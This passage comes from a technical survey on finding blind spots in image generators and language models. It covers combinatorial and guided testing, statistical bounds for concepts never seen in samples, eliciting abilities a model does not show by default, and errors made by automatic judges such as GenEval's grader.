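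The learned order carries over to concepts more easily, since a tester can record which combinations earlier models got wrong. Its main drawback is the number of calls needed to collect results from other models, which was about 330,000 to 420,000 for three models, compared with 10,000 to 13,000 to test 300 questions on a new model. The learned order makes most sense for a developer who already has results from earlier versions.

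### Did the combination cause the failure?

When a model fails after two changes, one change alone may have caused the failure, or the changes may have altered the correct answer. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) checks for both possibilities using four related inputs: the original, one with only the picture changed, one with only the text changed, and one with both changed. It counts a failure as joint only if the correct answer is the same for all four and the model gets only the last one wrong.

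VLTest edits a compressed version of a picture and then expands it. Compression and expansion can themselves alter small details, so to keep the comparison fair, Duan and colleagues also put the original picture through both steps without editing it. They then used a separate vision-language model to check whether the expected answer had stayed the same.

This procedure rejected 22.5% of 110,152 apparent joint failures. Most rejections came from the input with both changes, often because the correct answer had changed. In 8.3% of all cases, neither change altered the correct answer alone but the two together did, so checking the changes separately would not have caught the problem.

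Duan and colleagues also asked whether the remaining failures were more than the sum of two effects. For models that reveal their scores, they calculated a *margin*, which is how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the wrong one it eventually gave. If the effects simply add up, the margin for both changes should be

$$m_{\text{predicted}} = m_{\text{picture}} + m_{\text{text}} - m_{\text{original}}$$

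Suppose the original margin is 3 and each change alone lowers it to 1. The predicted margin with both changes is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so the model should fail even if the changes don't interact. If each change alone lowers the margin only to 2, the predicted margin is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and a failure would mean that the two changes interact.

Only 16.5% of the failures were interactions of this kind. In the other 83.5%, each change weakened the model's preference for the right answer, and together they reversed it. A tester who can see the scores could therefore look for single changes that almost cause a failure and combine those first. This would probably produce false alarms, because the actual margins were usually less negative than the formula predicted.

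Joint failures aren't limited to small models. VLTest found 112 to 250 joint failures per 1,000 joint tests in four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates aren't comparable with the far lower ones in M³-Test, because VLTest rewrites questions and edits the content of pictures, and it doesn't require a question to pass all the tests with only one change first.

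### Searching where failures are likely

A tester without results from earlier models can learn from the current test as it runs. In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) did this with applications built on language models, including an in-car assistant that recommends places to go. They described each request by 13 features, such as venue type, cuisine, minimum rating, tone and spelling mistakes. These features have 11,664,000 combinations, but each run made only about 1,000 tests.

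The search starts with 20 random combinations. A language model turns each one into a request, and the program scores the assistant's answer. The program then mixes and alters the features of the requests that caused a failure or came closest to causing one. For example, an Italian restaurant rated 4 and a German bar rated 5 could produce an Italian bar rated 5. Across three applications, STELLAR found 2.5 times as many failures on average as existing methods, and up to 4.3 times as many.

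These features are closer to concepts than blur or typos are, so STELLAR is better evidence than M³-Test that guided search works for combinations of concepts. But a search that keeps trying similar requests may find the same weakness many times. Sorokin and colleagues reduced this problem by removing near-duplicate requests, but two differently worded requests can still fail for the same reason.

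Adversarial Concept Search tries to predict which combinations will fail before anyone runs them. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, start from the idea that a network represents concepts as overlapping directions in its activations. If two directions are close together, the network may have trouble keeping the concepts apart when both are active. Lu and colleagues estimate each concept's direction from inputs that contain it, and calculate an interference score:

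$$\text{CI} = \max_{i \in S} \; \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S,\; j \neq i} |\cos(a_i, a_j)|$$

Here $S$ is the set of directions in the combination, $|S|$ is their number, and $a_i$ and $a_j$ are two of them. For two concepts with one direction each, the score is half the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the directions. Perpendicular directions score 0, while (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) score 0.3. Combinations with higher scores are predicted to fail more often.

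Lu and colleagues first tried this on small networks that they trained to follow artificial commands such as "jump twice". Commands with higher scores failed more often. The correlations were weak, at most 0.28 in magnitude, but in 11 of 13 settings they were stronger than the correlations for how often the concepts appeared in the training data, alone or together.

Lu and colleagues then gave language models two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, using only questions whose steps the model could answer separately. Llama-3.2-3B still failed on 78.4% of them. The researchers ranked the questions by interference and measured how well the ranking put failures first, using the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.784 on these questions. Theirs scored 0.873, clearly better than random, but it still ranked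 many failures too low. The rankings also predicted failures for OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B.

The third task was recalling facts in ten languages. Lu and colleagues compared the activations for a fact in English with the main directions for the other language, so they didn't need to translate the question. The score predicted failures for three models, except for Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers suggest that Qwen has learned enough Chinese to store facts in it directly, without combining an English fact with the Chinese language.

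Activations differ greatly between types of prompt, which can hide the differences between concepts. Lu and colleagues therefore grouped similar prompts and subtracted each group's average before calculating the angles. Without this correction, the score for two-step questions fell to 0.778, slightly worse than random. They found the groups by looking at plots of the activations, so another tester might group the prompts differently.

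The results are stronger evidence that the rankings predict failures than that interference causes them. If interference inside a particular model causes its failures, that model's own ranking should predict them much better than another model's ranking. Lu and colleagues tested this with 75 small networks trained on the same data with different random seeds. For each network, they ordered all 75 rankings from worst to best at predicting its failures. The network's own ranking came 42nd on average, compared with 38th expected by chance. The difference is real but small, so the rankings seem to reflect mostly what the networks have in common. Similarly, in M³-Test, an order learned from other models found almost as many affected questions as one learned from the same model.

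Adversarial Concept Search needs access to a model's activations, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. It also needs a direction for each concept, which a model may not have if it never learned the concept. The experiments cover only language models, and the idea hasn't been tested on image generators.

### Uniform coverage or guided search?

Guided search usually finds more failures for the same number of tests. Uniform coverage makes it easier to say what a successful test shows.

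| Approach | What it is best at finding | What it shows if every test passes |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise covering array | A pair that causes failure in every context | No listed pair fails every time |
| Random combinations | Common failures | The failure rate is probably below a certain limit |
| Guided search | Failures where earlier results or the model's activations suggest a risk | The tested combinations passed |

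If the judge makes no mistakes, a covering array is guaranteed to detect any combination it covers that always causes a failure, but not one that fails only some of the time. If "umbrella" with "snow" fails half the time, for example, a single test of the pair has an even chance of missing the problem.

Random testing instead gives a statistical upper limit on the failure rate. If 300 random combinations all pass, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Even a rate that low may not be enough. In M³-Test, the Qwen models had joint failure rates well below 1%, but more than a quarter of the questions still had a hidden failure.

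A guided search that finds no failures is only weak evidence about the combinations it skipped. After 25 tests in the learned order, Qwen2.5-VL still failed another joint change on 7.5% of the questions it had passed, compared with 12.3% after the strongest-first order. Wan and Wang could measure these rates only because they ran all 400 tests. An order learned from older models may also put the tests that expose a new model's unusual weaknesses last, and an interference score can miss failures that have another cause.

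A sensible plan for testing an image generator is to start with a small covering array, which can reveal failing pairs that nobody suspected. The tester can then use most of the remaining tests for combinations similar to those that failed, or for combinations that earlier models got wrong. Estimating the overall failure rate requires a separate random sample, because the guided tests concentrate on difficult cases.

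## Absent from the sample or beyond the model

A concept can be missing from a set of outputs even though the model can produce it. The set may be too small to include it, or the prompts may not bring it out. A tester has to check both possibilities before saying that the model can't produce the concept.

### What zero sightings show

The 1% limit on the failure rate after 300 passed tests is one case of a general rule. If a model produces a concept with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent samples, the 95% limit on $p$ after no sightings is the rate at which the chance of seeing nothing is 5%:

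$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Drug researchers call the result the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it for side effects that no trial patient experienced.

For 10,000 pictures, the limit is 3 in 10,000. A model that draws sundials at that rate has a 5% chance of drawing none in 10,000 pictures, and a model that draws them at a rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance. Such rates can still matter, because a service that makes ten million pictures a day would produce 3,000 sundials a day at the higher rate.

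The limit applies to one concept at a time. If a dictionary contains 1,000 concepts that each appear an average of three times in 10,000 pictures, about 50 of them will be missing from a sample of that size by chance.

A concept missing from a model's generated pictures is a blind spot only if it should have appeared there. Suppose a tester compares equal numbers of real and generated pictures, as Bohacek and colleagues did with 10,000 pairs, and finds a concept in $k$ real pictures and no generated ones. If the concept were equally common in both, the chance that all $k$ pictures containing it would be real is $(1/2)^k$. This is 6% for four pictures and 3% for five, so a concept must appear in at least five real pictures before its absence from the generated ones is significant at the usual 5% level. If the tester checks 32,000 concepts and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, the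 concept must appear in at least 20.

The rule of three also assumes that the judge would have recognized the concept and that the samples are independent, which pictures from the same prompt often aren't. Suppose the 10,000 pictures come from 100 prompts, 100 from each, and the prompt almost completely determines whether the concept appears. The tester then has something closer to 100 samples than 10,000, and the limit is about 3% of prompts.

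In language models, the chance of a behavior can vary enormously from prompt to prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated this chance for each prompt. The highest estimate rose predictably as prompts were added, which made it possible to forecast rare behaviors for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as had been tested. These estimates carry more information than a count of zero, because two prompts that both failed to trigger a behavior may have had very different chances of triggering it.

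### How much is still unseen?

A tester must already have a particular concept in mind to use the rule of three. With *Good-Turing estimation*, they can estimate how often new concepts will turn up, whatever those concepts are.

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 samples that show one concept each, and 120 concepts appear exactly once. Pick any of the samples and imagine that it had come last. It would have shown a new concept only if its concept appears nowhere else in the set, which is true of 120 of the 10,000 samples. The chance that the next sample will show a new concept should be about the same:

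$$P(\text{next is new}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{120}{10{,}000} = 1.2\%$$

Here $f_1$ is the number of concepts that appear exactly once. Alan Turing developed the method while breaking the Enigma codes. *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing to estimate the chance that the next test will reveal something new.

The estimate doesn't show how many concepts remain unseen. A 1.2% chance could come from about 40 concepts that each appear on average three times in 10,000 samples, or from 12,000 that each appear once in a million. The estimate also varies randomly, since another 10,000 samples might easily contain 100 or 140 concepts that appear once. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) reduced the mean squared error by about 20% with an algorithm that searches for a suitable formula for each set of samples.

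Because most pictures contain several concepts, the ratio $f_1/n$ estimates the number of new concepts to expect in the next picture, not the chance that it contains any. To estimate that chance, a tester should count the pictures that have at least one concept found in no other picture. If all 120 unique concepts were in the same ten pictures, the chance would be only about 0.1%.

Fixed prompts can make the estimate useless for predicting what users are likely to see. If a benchmark has prompts for 100 different objects and the model draws each one 100 times, few objects will appear exactly once, and the estimate will be close to zero. It correctly predicts that more pictures from the same prompts will show little that is new, but it doesn't apply to other prompts. If the benchmark instead has one prompt for each of 10,000 different objects, and the model draws them all, the estimate is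 100% because the list has no repeats. To predict what users are likely to see, a tester needs to sample prompts at random from users' requests.

### How many theorems does a language model know?

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a version of this method to estimate how much knowledge language models have but haven't shown. They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems and checked the answers against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases. Names that led to the same page counted as one theorem.

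They then estimated how many new theorems would appear in a further sample $t$ times as large:

$$\hat{N}_{\text{unseen}}(t) = \sum_{s=1}^{k} h_s\, n_s, \qquad h_s = -(-t)^s\, P\!\left(\text{Bin}\!\left(k, \tfrac{1}{t+1}\right) \ge s\right)$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of theorems that appeared exactly $s$ times, and $k$ is the highest count the formula uses. The last factor is the chance of at least $s$ successes in $k$ trials that each succeed with probability $1/(t+1)$. It stops the later terms from becoming enormous.

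Suppose 120 theorems appeared once, 50 twice and 30 three times, and the tester wants to know how many new theorems a second sample of the same size would add. With $t = 1$ and $k = 3$, the weights are 7/8, −1/2 and 1/8, so the estimate is 105 − 25 + 3.75, or about 84.

Li and colleagues set $t$ to 100, which corresponds to another 60 million answers. Six of their nine models gave these results:

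| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Estimated total, including lemmas, laws and similar results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 2,645 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 1,703 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 2,410 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 203 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 293 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 478 |

GPT-4o named fewer theorems than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its estimated total is higher because more of its theorems came up only rarely. Li and colleagues consider the ranking by estimated total more plausible than the ranking by observed count, since GPT-4o was trained on more data.

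But the totals for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini can't both be right. The last column includes every theorem as well as other results, so it can't be smaller than the column before it. The disease totals have the same problem, with Mistral 7B listed at 1,723 diseases of particular body parts but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds.

These contradictions probably come from extrapolating too far. When Li and colleagues hid part of their data and predicted it from the rest, the predictions were accurate, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the rest. At $t = 100$ the formula is much more sensitive. With $k = 8$, which worked best for most models, each theorem seen once adds 7.7 to the estimate, each seen twice subtracts 26, and each seen three times adds 52.

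The totals also depend on how the model is prompted. Clearer instructions and longer lists raised both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total, as did a setting that makes the model choose less likely words more often. A model's knowledge doesn't change with the wording of the request, so the estimate must measure how many theorems the model would list in response to a particular request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would probably recognize far more than 201 theorems if asked about them by name.

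### Absent by default, present on request

Drawing more samples from the same prompts can't show what the model would produce from other prompts. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show an ability it has by changing the prompt or the model's internal activations.

*DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) separates what an image generator does by default from what it can do when asked. It uses coarse prompts, which name an object without describing it ("A table in a living room"), and dense prompts, which add an attribute ("A glass table in a living room"). A vision-language model then estimates how likely each picture is to show a glass table, a wooden table and so on.

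For each attribute $a$, the score $S(a)$ is its average estimate minus the average for the other attributes of the same type. The *Does-It* and *Can-It* metrics are

$$\text{Does-It} = 1 - \text{mean}\,|S(a)| \text{ on coarse prompts}, \qquad \text{Can-It} = \text{mean } S(a) \text{ on prompts that request } a$$

Suppose the coarse prompt gives averages of 0.9 for wood, 0.1 for glass and 0.2 for metal. The scores are 0.75, −0.45 and −0.30, so Does-It is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the prompt for a glass table gives 0.8 for glass, 0.2 for wood and 0.1 for metal, the Can-It score for glass is 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65. The model can therefore draw glass tables, although it rarely does so by default.

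The benchmark has 30 kinds of object, 494 attributes and 14,641 dense prompts, with 30 pictures for each. By default, all four models drew mostly wooden tables and passenger planes, but some could draw glass tables and military planes on request. But all four put pillows and blankets on beds even when the prompt asked for none. Only Meta's internal model, Flow-Int, had trouble with convertible cars.

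The opposite failure also occurred. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew birds with closed wings when the prompt only mentioned a bird, but struggled when the prompt asked for closed wings. Flow-Int did the same with full refrigerators. Failing to draw a concept on request therefore doesn't prove that a model can't draw it. Testers should also look for the concept in images from more general prompts.

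The summary scores are less useful than these individual results. Teotia and colleagues report that larger models follow requests better but vary less by default. Does-It fell from 0.815 for the smallest model to 0.785 for the largest. But the largest model wasn't the best at following requests, and four models from different developers are too few to isolate the effect of size. A better-controlled comparison changed only the setting for how strongly Flow-Int follows its prompts. Raising it from 2 to 7.5 increased Can-It from 0.261 to 0.315 and lowered Does-It from 0.839 to 0.802.

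Does-It also depends on the number of attributes. A model that draws only wooden tables scores 0.33 if the list has three materials and 0.80 if it has ten. If a model draws no table at all, every material should get an estimate near zero, which makes Does-It close to a perfect 1.

### The same concept in seven languages

An earlier benchmark, CoCo-CroLa, showed that a model may draw a concept when prompted in one language but not in another. In *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models*, Saxon and Wang (2023) translated 193 nouns into seven languages and put them in prompts like "a photograph of a dog". Nine models drew ten pictures for each noun in each language.

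The main score compares the pictures with those from the model's main training language, usually English:

$$X_c = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \sum_j \text{sim}\big(F(I_i),\, F(I'_j)\big)$$

Here $I_i$ are the pictures from the translated prompt, $I'_j$ are those from the English prompt, $F$ turns each picture into a list of numbers, and sim is the cosine similarity of two such lists. DALL-E Mega averaged 0.81 in English, 0.65 in Spanish, 0.32 in Japanese and 0.28 in Hebrew.

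DALL-E Mega drew dogs when given the English word "dog" but drew people when given the Japanese word for it. The model could draw dogs, so it must have failed to connect the Japanese word to the concept. Hebrew prompts often produced a desert or Mediterranean landscape, whatever the noun was. A tester who used only Japanese or Hebrew prompts could have wrongly concluded that these models couldn't draw many common objects.

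A low score can also come from a bad translation that the model followed correctly. *Lost in Translation?* (2024) examines such errors in the benchmark. The English pictures aren't always a good standard either. DALL-E 2's pictures for "prince" included portraits, toys and dogs, so even a perfect set of pictures from another language would have matched them poorly. The models date from 2021 and 2022, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

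### Abilities that prompts don't reach

Some concepts rarely appear in generated images even when the prompt is clear. *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models* (2023) reports that diffusion models can draw concepts that are rare in their training data if the starting noise is carefully chosen. According to *ADAPT* (2026), the search for suitable noise uses a few reference pictures of the concept. These pictures may supply information that the model lacks, which makes the result harder to interpret. A method fitted more closely to the missing concept gives weaker evidence that the model could already draw it.

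The problem persists. In *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, pictures generated for "A yawning orange" tend toward ordinary oranges.

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, studied the question in a small diffusion model whose training data they controlled completely. They trained it on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, and tested whether it could draw small blue ones. Its "prompts" were numbers for size and color. At different points in training, they tried three ways of getting a small blue circle:

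- an ordinary prompt
- an exaggerated prompt, with a stronger blue than in training
- a direct change to the model's activations, which added the component for "blue" or "small"

Ordinary prompts worked in some of the five runs after about 8,000 training steps and never worked in the others. The other two methods worked in every run from about 6,000 steps. Park and colleagues call an ability *hidden* when such methods reveal it but ordinary prompts don't.

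They then put the prompt-processing part of a fully trained model into earlier versions of the same model. Those versions could follow ordinary prompts from about the point in training when the other two methods began to work. The later training therefore seems mainly to have connected the prompt to an ability the model already had.

Park and colleagues found a similar gap with photographs of celebrities. The model never learned to draw women with hats from ordinary prompts, even after two million training steps, but changing its activations produced them from about 500,000 steps onward.

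Before step 6,000, none of the three methods got the model to produce small blue circles. Park and colleagues conclude that the model didn't yet have the ability. Another method might have worked, but the same three succeeded on later versions of the model, so their earlier failure is still some evidence that the ability was missing. When an elicitation method fails on a large model, a tester should likewise check that the method works for similar concepts the model is known to have.

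### Tests in large language models

Experiments on larger models also reveal abilities that don't appear with a simple prompt, although a better prompt often reveals them too. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for sparse autoencoder features whose activation changes when a prompt asks a model to reason step by step. They then gave the model a prompt that asked for a direct answer and changed one or a few of these features at the first generated token.

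On the GSM8K mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 24.5% to 73.3%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning gave 79.3%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the corresponding figures were 46.7%, 88.8% and 96.1%. A tester who used only the direct prompt would have badly underestimated both models. But an ordinary prompt was enough to bring out these abilities, unlike the hidden abilities in Park and colleagues' experiments.

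The change gave no consistent improvement on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. This doesn't prove that the models lacked the necessary knowledge, since the features came from mathematics problems. Step-by-step prompts did worse than direct ones for all six models, possibly because of a length limit. The two Qwen models' answers averaged almost 510 tokens and hardly varied in length, so many may have hit the limit before reaching a conclusion.

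*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) is a more ambitious test of whether a model can reason before its reasoning training. A base model writes the text, while a version trained to reason decides when to activate each reasoning step. Good results would suggest that the base model already had the skills. But the researchers fit the changes that activate these steps to the trained model's answers, so some of the skill could come from the trained model.

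A model can also represent something without being able to act on it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) identifies a direction in a base model's activations with this property. Adding the direction to a related reasoning model made it go back and reconsider its work, but adding it to the base model did not.

### Knowledge that never reaches the output

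In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers from models and also examined the models' activations. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. On 56% of the questions, every answer was wrong. By the rule of three, the chance that a sampled answer to any one of these questions would be right was probably below 0.3%.

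The researchers then added the right answer to the list and trained a simple classifier to judge answers from the model's activations. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

Knowledge here is the share of answer pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer scored higher. Measured knowledge was 40% higher on average when the scores were based on the model's activations than when they were based on its output probabilities. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

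This is good evidence that the models contain information they don't express. It doesn't show that they can produce the answers themselves, because the researchers supplied them. Similarly, people can often recognize a name they couldn't have recalled. Using the classifier to choose among the sampled answers improved accuracy by a relative 12%. A further 40% gain wasn't possible because the right answers weren't in the samples.

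Sometimes a model ranks the right answer near the top but not first. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024), Llama 3 8B ranked the right answer first on only 17.2% of questions from one dataset, but among its top five on 57.9%.

The gap extends beyond facts. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on models' activations to predict what kind of outside help a request needed, such as looking something up or changing something in the world. The classifiers were more reliable than the models' own answers to the same question, though this partly reflects the classifiers' extra training on 1,600 labeled requests.

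Classifiers can also fail on new kinds of data. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, tested earlier claims that classifiers can detect from a model's activations whether a statement is true. The claims held only in part, and the classifiers had trouble with statements written by language models.

### What a tester can conclude

| Result | Justified conclusion | What remains possible |
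|---|---|---|
| No sightings in $n$ independent samples | The rate for these prompts is probably below 3/n | The concept is rare, or other prompts produce it |
| Missing by default, present on request | The model can produce it but usually doesn't | It may fail in other contexts |
| Missing on request, present by default or in another language | The model can produce it, but this request doesn't work | A different wording may work |
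| Present only after a change to the noise or activations | The model can produce it with this help | The method may have supplied part of the ability |
| Detectable in the activations but never in the output | The model contains relevant information | It may be unable to use that information |
| Missing with every method, though the same methods work for similar concepts | The model probably lacks the ability | An untried method may work |

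## Errors made by judges and concept detectors

A judge can make a model seem to lack a concept by rejecting correct pictures, or hide a real gap by accepting wrong ones. The encoder behind a learned dictionary can cause similar errors, as can captions that leave out things the real picture shows.

### How GenEval grades a picture

GenEval's standard grader has stayed the same since 2023, while image models have changed a great deal. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GENEVAL*, built it from two vision models and a few fixed rules. The prompts are short, such as "a photo of three apples", and use 80 kinds of object. The grader works as follows:

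1. A detector, Mask2Former, outlines each object it finds and gives it a confidence score. The grader ignores scores below 0.3, or below 0.9 for counting prompts, where the detector tends to report too many objects.
2. For a counting prompt, the number of detected objects must match the request.
3. For a position prompt, the grader compares the centers of the boxes around the two objects, which must be a minimum distance apart.
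4. For a color prompt, it crops the object, replaces the background with gray, and uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to choose the most likely color.

A picture passes only if it meets every requirement.

These rules can mark a correct picture as wrong. An oddly shaped apple isn't counted if the detector's confidence is 0.85. A picture of a suitcase under a table may fail because the two bounding boxes overlap. If an object has holes, the background showing through can change the color that CLIP assigns to it. The detector was trained on COCO, a collection of photographs, so it has trouble with clip art. It also can't check hands, because COCO has no category for fingers.

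The grader was still good by 2023 standards. On 1,200 pictures, it agreed with people 83% of the time, compared with 88% agreement between people.

### How a judge's mistakes become a blind spot

Suppose a model draws umbrellas correctly in 95% of pictures, but the judge misses 20% of the correct ones. The model's score is 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%. If the model draws chairs equally well and the judge misses only 2% of those, the score for chairs is 93%. Umbrellas look like a weakness, and testing more pictures won't help, because the score will only get closer to 76%.

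Judges also accept some wrong pictures. If $p$ is the true success rate, $f$ the share of correct pictures that the judge fails, and $g$ the share of wrong pictures that it passes, the measured score is

$$q = p(1-f) + (1-p)g$$

If a model gets a concept right 40% of the time, and the judge passes every correct picture and half of the wrong ones, the score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%, which makes a serious weakness look mild.

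Judge errors add up when a prompt has several requirements. Suppose a prompt has four requirements and the model always meets them, but the judge independently misses each one 10% of the time. The picture then passes only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A perfect model would seem to get worse as prompts gained requirements, which a tester could mistake for difficulty combining concepts.

### Why a fixed grader falls behind

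Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, checked the original grader against people. They collected 23,226 annotations of pictures from eight models, with three people judging each picture. These are some of the scores on the original prompts:

| Model | Original grader | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 3.1 |
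| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 7.4 |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 17.7 |

The grader scored Gemini below Bagel, while human raters scored Gemini more than five points higher than Bagel. Papers often report improvements of 2 or 3 points on GenEval, so errors of this size can change which model seems better. With longer versions of the prompts, human raters gave Gemini a score of 96.7%, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

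Kamath and colleagues call the growing difference *benchmark drift* and attribute it to changes in models' pictures. But some of the growth would occur even if the grader's error rates never changed, because as models improve, the grader has more correct pictures to fail and fewer wrong ones to pass. A grader that always failed 20% of correct pictures and passed 19% of wrong ones would score Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 44.9%, Stable Diffusion XL at 53.5% and Gemini at 75.8%, almost exactly the reported figures.

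Fixed error rates don't fully explain the scores, though. A grader with those rates would give Qwen-Image about 75%, but Qwen-Image actually scored 81.4%. Since people rated Qwen-Image and Gemini almost equally, the grader's error rates must differ between models. In one case, it labelled a correctly placed toothbrush in a picture by Bagel as a bird. Kamath and colleagues think the likely cause is COCO, whose photographs mostly show toothbrushes in a bathroom or in someone's hand, and birds in the air.

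A test of newer judges gives better evidence of drift. VQAScore shows a picture to a vision-language model, asks whether it matches the prompt, and uses the probability that the model answers "yes" as the score. Kamath and colleagues measured how often this score ranks a correct picture above a wrong one, which doesn't depend on how many pictures are correct. They tested three vision-language models as judges, and each ranked pictures well for image generators released before it but steadily worse for those released after it.

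*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (November 2026), a paper on training image models, still reports GenEval scores from the original detector, although it uses two vision-language models as judges for another benchmark.

### What GenEval 2 changes

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts and 40 kinds of object, half of them from outside COCO. The prompts also include materials, patterns, actions such as "chasing", and numbers up to seven. Each prompt has 3 to 10 requirements, called atoms. For example, "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five.

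People judged a sample of the pictures, marking each requirement separately. Gemini met 84.4% of the requirements but met all of them for only 31.0% of the prompts. It scored 99% on objects but about 70% each on counts and positions. Qwen-Image, given longer versions of the prompts, had the highest share of prompts with every requirement met, at 35.8%.

The automatic judge, Soft-TIFA, gives a vision-language model one question about each requirement and records the probability of the right answer. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities estimates the share of requirements met. The geometric mean is meant to show whether the whole prompt succeeded:

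$$\text{score} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(a_i)\Big)^{1/N}$$

where $P(a_i)$ is the probability of the right answer to question $i$ and $N$ is the number of questions. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.63 and the geometric mean is 0.43.

The geometric mean ranked a correct picture above a wrong one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore. Its ranking also worsened less on image generators newer than the judge. But it overestimates how many prompts succeed. The picture in the example probably failed one requirement, yet it still scores 0.43. Soft-TIFA's estimated success rate was higher than people's for all eight models. For Gemini, it was 44.6%, compared with 31.0% from people.

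Soft-TIFA is much too strict about actions. It gave FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini an average of 31.4% on verbs, while people gave them 65.0%. This can make actions look like a major blind spot. In the *EPIC* experiments, for example, the image generator FLUX.2-Klein-9B scored 95.8% on objects and 37.6% on verbs. Actions may well be harder to draw, but part of that difference probably comes from the judge.

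### What an audit of failures can show

In the *EPIC* audit, GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of the 227 pictures that GenEval's grader had failed. The audit found likely grader errors in every category. GPT-5.5 accepted all 16 of the failed pictures of two objects, 32 of 36 for position, and 29 of 41 for the color of a single object. For example, the grader had missed the toothbrush in a picture of a toothbrush below a pizza, and had labeled a red apple pink in another picture.

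The 83.7% is a share of the pictures the grader failed, not of all correct pictures. The reported scores match GenEval's usual four pictures for each of 553 prompts, or 2,212 in total, so 1,985 passed and 227 failed. If GPT-5.5 was right about the failures and every pass was deserved, the grader wrongly failed 190 of 2,175 correct pictures, or 8.7%. The method's true score would then be 98.3% rather than 89.7%.

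But nobody checked the passes. If 5% of them were wrong, the true score would be about 94%, and any mistakes by GPT-5.5 would change it further.

A second audit in the same paper is more informative because it includes both passes and failures. *EPIC* checks each requirement with its own set of tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol repeated 1,000 of these checks without seeing the tools' results. By GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments, 91.7% of the requirements that the tools passed were met, but the tools passed only 61.8% of the requirements that were met. They passed 85.1% of the met requirements for visible text and 36.7% of those for actions.

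If a model succeeded 90% of the time on both text and actions, tools with these miss rates would report about 77% for text and 33% for actions, not counting wrong pictures that passed. The audit counted "uncertain" answers from the tools as not recognizing the requirement. Reporting them separately would prevent some of these apparent failures.

### Which metrics agree with people?

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari et al., 2025) compared 12 metrics with human scores for 2,400 pictures. CLIPScore measures the similarity between CLIP's features for the prompt and the picture. ImageReward and HPS are models trained on people's preferences. Most of the others, including TIFA, DSG, DA Score and VQAScore, use a model that answers questions about the picture.

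| Type of prompt | Metric closest to people | Its correlation | CLIPScore's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | DA Score | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Shape | ImageReward | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Texture | ImageReward | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Position in two dimensions | VQAScore | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Position in depth | DSG | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Other relations, such as holding | HPS | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Number | TIFA | 0.53 | 0.22 |
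| Several requirements | VQAScore | 0.64 | 0.28 |

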